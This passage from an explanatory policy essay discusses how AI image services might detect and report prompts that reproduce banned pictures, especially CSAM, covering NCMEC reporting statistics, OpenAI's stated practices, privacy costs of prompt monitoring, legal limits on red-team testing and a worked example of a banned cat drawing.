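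Researchers, moderators, lawyers and victims may have good reasons to submit a listed prompt. A woman who finds a prompt with her name in it might paste it into a chatbot and ask for help writing a complaint. A filter that checks only for the prompt's text would block her request along with an offender's. Training the language model itself has the advantage that it can take the rest of the message into account, though an offender can claim to be a victim. The sensible approach is to let a chatbot discuss the prompt and help with the complaint, but to have an image generator refuse to run it for anyone outside a vetted programme.

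People can already report "predatory text" to NCMEC, which notifies websites about it as well as about images. This category includes personal information about an identified child victim, so a public post with a prompt that names such a child could qualify. NCMEC could then ask the site to remove the post even if nobody had found a picture.

Monitoring prompts also intrudes on privacy. People type things into chatbots that they would not tell a colleague. The provider's computers have to process every prompt to answer it, so the main intrusion comes from keeping the prompts, letting staff read them and sending them to the police. Checking for exact matches against a short list reveals little about people whose prompts don't match. Account monitoring is the most intrusive design because it needs a history of each person's requests.

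Amazon's reports to NCMEC show the risk of matching too loosely. In the first half of 2025, Amazon filed 380,000 reports labelled "Generative AI". Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that they came from comparing training data for Amazon's models with hashes of known CSAM. Amazon later said it had deliberately set a broad threshold, which produced "a high percentage of false positives". NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned of this only in January 2026. Those reports concerned files in a dataset and accused no user, but if a provider matched prompts as loosely and reported every match automatically, it would wrongly report a user with each false positive.

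Finally, people can switch to open-weight models, which no provider monitors. The most committed offenders already avoid hosted services, so recognising requests on those services will do little to stop them. It may still stop people who lack the skill or hardware to run a model themselves, and it keeps ordinary users from receiving an illegal picture by accident. Those benefits justify an inexpensive check on pictures, but probably not a large system for storing and reading everyone's prompts.

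### What developers say they do

OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), one of the more detailed published accounts, describes training models to refuse and using hash matching to find known CSAM. The hashes come from OpenAI's child-safety team and a library kept by Thorn. A classifier checks users' uploads for new CSAM. OpenAI also uses "prompt-level detection" and classifiers that consider context, and staff review a case only after a classifier has flagged it.

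The post mentions no list of prompts known to reproduce particular pictures. The closest practice is checking uploaded images against hashes of known images. NCMEC runs a service called Take It Down, separate from the American law of the same name, for people worried about sexual images of themselves taken before they were 18. The service hashes each image and passes the hash to participating companies. In a letter published on Senator Jeanne Shaheen's website, OpenAI says it checks all image uploads against these hashes, except those from customers who meet "stringent requirements" for an exemption. A provider could also check the pictures its model makes against these hashes, though exact hashes would miss most regenerated copies.

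OpenAI says it reports all CSAM to NCMEC, including requests for it, and immediately bans the accounts involved. It says it also bans users who try to get sexual stories or role-play about children, but reports them only "when apparent CSAM is involved". If the user came through another company's app, OpenAI tells that company and gives it a chance to ban the person. If the problem persists, OpenAI bans the company too. Some banned users open new accounts, and a team of investigators looks for them.

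OpenAI also wants American states to make clear that deliberately prompting a model for CSAM is a criminal attempt even if safeguards block the request. That is reasonable when the prompt openly describes abuse. But a match with a listed prompt that looks innocent would be poor evidence of an attempt, because the user may not know what it produces.

Other companies have disclosed less. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports that Anthropic said its own experts test its models for child sexual exploitation material but didn't explain how. Mithani suggests that fear of prosecution may keep companies from discussing such tests. Amazon told the news site Engadget that it removes known CSAM from training data and knows of no case in which its models generated any (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training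 data*).

### A report without a picture

A report about a refused prompt can be detailed or nearly empty. American companies have to report suspected CSAM to NCMEC, but most of the form is optional, according to Pfefferkorn's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* in Techdirt. The form has one checkbox labelled "Generative AI" and an optional free-text box where the company can explain what happened.

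OpenAI recommends that reports include the account's identifiers, the prompt and its metadata, the user's likely location, and the order and time of events, such as repeated attempts. If the banned subject were a cat with a sign, a useful report would include the account's email address, the exact wording of four versions of the prompt typed within ten minutes, and a note that the model refused them all. A report with only a ticked box and an account number would be a poor one.

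The company's description matters more when a report has no picture. NCMEC's staff can examine a reported image and add a missing label. Between 2023 and 2025 they classed more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while companies had labelled only about 11,000, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. With a text-only report, staff have no file to examine. The report may also be harder to pass to a particular police force. NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if it gives the police enough to act on, usually user details, imagery and a possible location, and marks thinner reports "informational".

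NCMEC publishes no separate count of text-only prompts. A later version of the same page divides the 2025 reports linked to AI, now without 1.1 million from Amazon that contained nothing the police could use, as follows:

| What NCMEC counted in 2025 | Reports |
|---|---|
| CSAM found in training data | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | 7,000+ |
| Users uploading a file and adding a text prompt to try to generate CSAM | 30,000+ |
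| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file, with no text prompt in the report | 145,000+ |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ |
| Some link with AI, but too little information to tell what | 200,000+ |

This table has no obvious category for a refused request for a picture when nothing was uploaded. Such a request might be counted under "other uses" or among the 200,000 reports that NCMEC couldn't classify, which are about half the total. An earlier version of the page gave the number of unclassified reports as more than 133,000.

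The figures don't count offenders either. OpenAI notes it may send several reports about one user or one piece of content. Changes in what companies report also affect the trend. NCMEC's *Briefly* explains that the total rose to 67,000 in 2024 partly because companies had begun reporting text prompts and uploads used as prompts.

Pfefferkorn asked NCMEC to replace the single checkbox with more specific choices. NCMEC replied that it was in the early stages of a multi-year rebuild of its reporting system, but that reports would still be only as good as the information companies gave. A separate box for "text prompt, no image produced" would be a simple improvement, because it would let researchers see how often people try such prompts on hosted services, which nobody can tell from the present totals.

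### Testing a prompt without breaking the law

Before adding a prompt to a list, somebody has to know what it produces, and running it may create illegal material. If an analyst finds an illegal picture with its generation parameters still in the file, both can go on the list without anyone running the model. But that doesn't show whether the prompt still works on a newer version of the model, or whether a new safeguard stops it.

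Companies usually answer such questions by red-teaming, or attacking their own systems to find weaknesses. OpenAI says American law makes it illegal to do this with CSAM, even simulated CSAM. The *Anderegg* ruling does little to protect companies, since it covered only possession at home.

Stanford's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) found that legal risk was hindering this kind of testing at mainstream AI companies. The researchers interviewed 52 people, including platform staff, police and legislators. Pfefferkorn, who co-wrote the report, told Mithani that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders face no such limits.

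Some companies rely on authorised partners for testing. Thorn's engineers have to wait for these partners to report how its detection models perform on real CSAM, which slows each round of improvement. Developers can also test whether a model combines harmless concepts. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani that in preliminary results, a model could still draw a child wearing glasses after its developers had filtered out about 94 per cent of the training images for a concept such as "children". This suggests that removing most pictures of a subject doesn't stop a model from combining it with others, though such a test can't establish what a particular prompt returns.

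The Stanford researchers prefer a narrow federal law protecting companies that test their models. Other options are weaker. The Department of Justice could promise not to prosecute, as it did in 2022 for good-faith security research, or the president could issue an executive order, but a later administration could withdraw either one. Arkansas exempts testing from its own law, but that gives no protection against federal charges.

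The main worry about an exemption is that an offender might pose as a tester. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting the exemption to a company's employees and contractors. That would exclude some independent researchers but make false claims fairly easy to detect.

Britain has chosen to authorise testers individually. In the debate recorded by Parallel Parliament, the minister Lord Hanson said the Secretary of State would authorise people to test technology under strict conditions, and that breaking those conditions could be a crime. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) says the defence covers CSAM, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says permission can also cover possessing a CSA image-generator.

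The Act became law on 29 April 2026 (Kingsley Napley, 2026), but it only gives ministers the power to create the defence. Testers have no protection under it until the government makes regulations, Parliament approves them, and the government authorises the testers. Requiring authorisation makes it hard for an offender to pose as a tester, but a university group or small company may find permission harder to get than a large developer does.

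### A cat at a stove

Suppose a country bans one drawing, the cat at a stove from the café wall, and adds its perceptual hash to a list. Version 2 of a hosted image model has memorised the drawing. The plain prompt "a cat making pancakes" produces a near-duplicate with 30 per cent of seeds and a different cat with the rest. In one month, 10,000 people type the prompt once each, and almost none of them have heard of the drawing.

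If the provider relies on the model's own training, about 3,000 people receive the banned drawing, because version 2 finished training before the ban. The developer can train version 3 to refuse the prompt, but if version 3 no longer reproduces the drawing, its refusals would only annoy people who want a birthday card.

A filter on the prompt stops all 3,000 copies, along with about 7,000 harmless pictures. A filter on the finished picture lets the harmless ones through, but if it misses one copy in 20, about 150 people still receive the drawing. The service can retry each blocked request with another seed, so most users get a picture of a cat and don't notice that anything was blocked.

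Account monitoring alone does nothing about these 10,000 people, because one request for a cat making pancakes is not a pattern. It helps with a collector who knows about the drawing and tries 400 seeds. Those seeds would produce about 120 copies, and the picture filter would miss about six. If the provider paused the account after 20 attempts, the expected number of missed copies would fall to 0.3. A person should then review the account before the provider bans it, because a designer might also try hundreds of seeds to find a better cat.

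The provider should check the pictures, limit repeated attempts and report none of the 10,000 ordinary users. It should also tell the developers of version 2 that their model has memorised a banned drawing, since the memorisation causes the problem.

If the provider did list the prompt as well, the entry should apply only to version 2. When version 3 arrives, staff can run the prompt with 300 seeds. If none produces the drawing, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one seed in 100 does, and leave the prompt off the new version's list. If the prompt had produced CSAM instead of the cat, an American provider would risk committing a crime by running that test, so the prompt might stay blocked long after it had become harmless.
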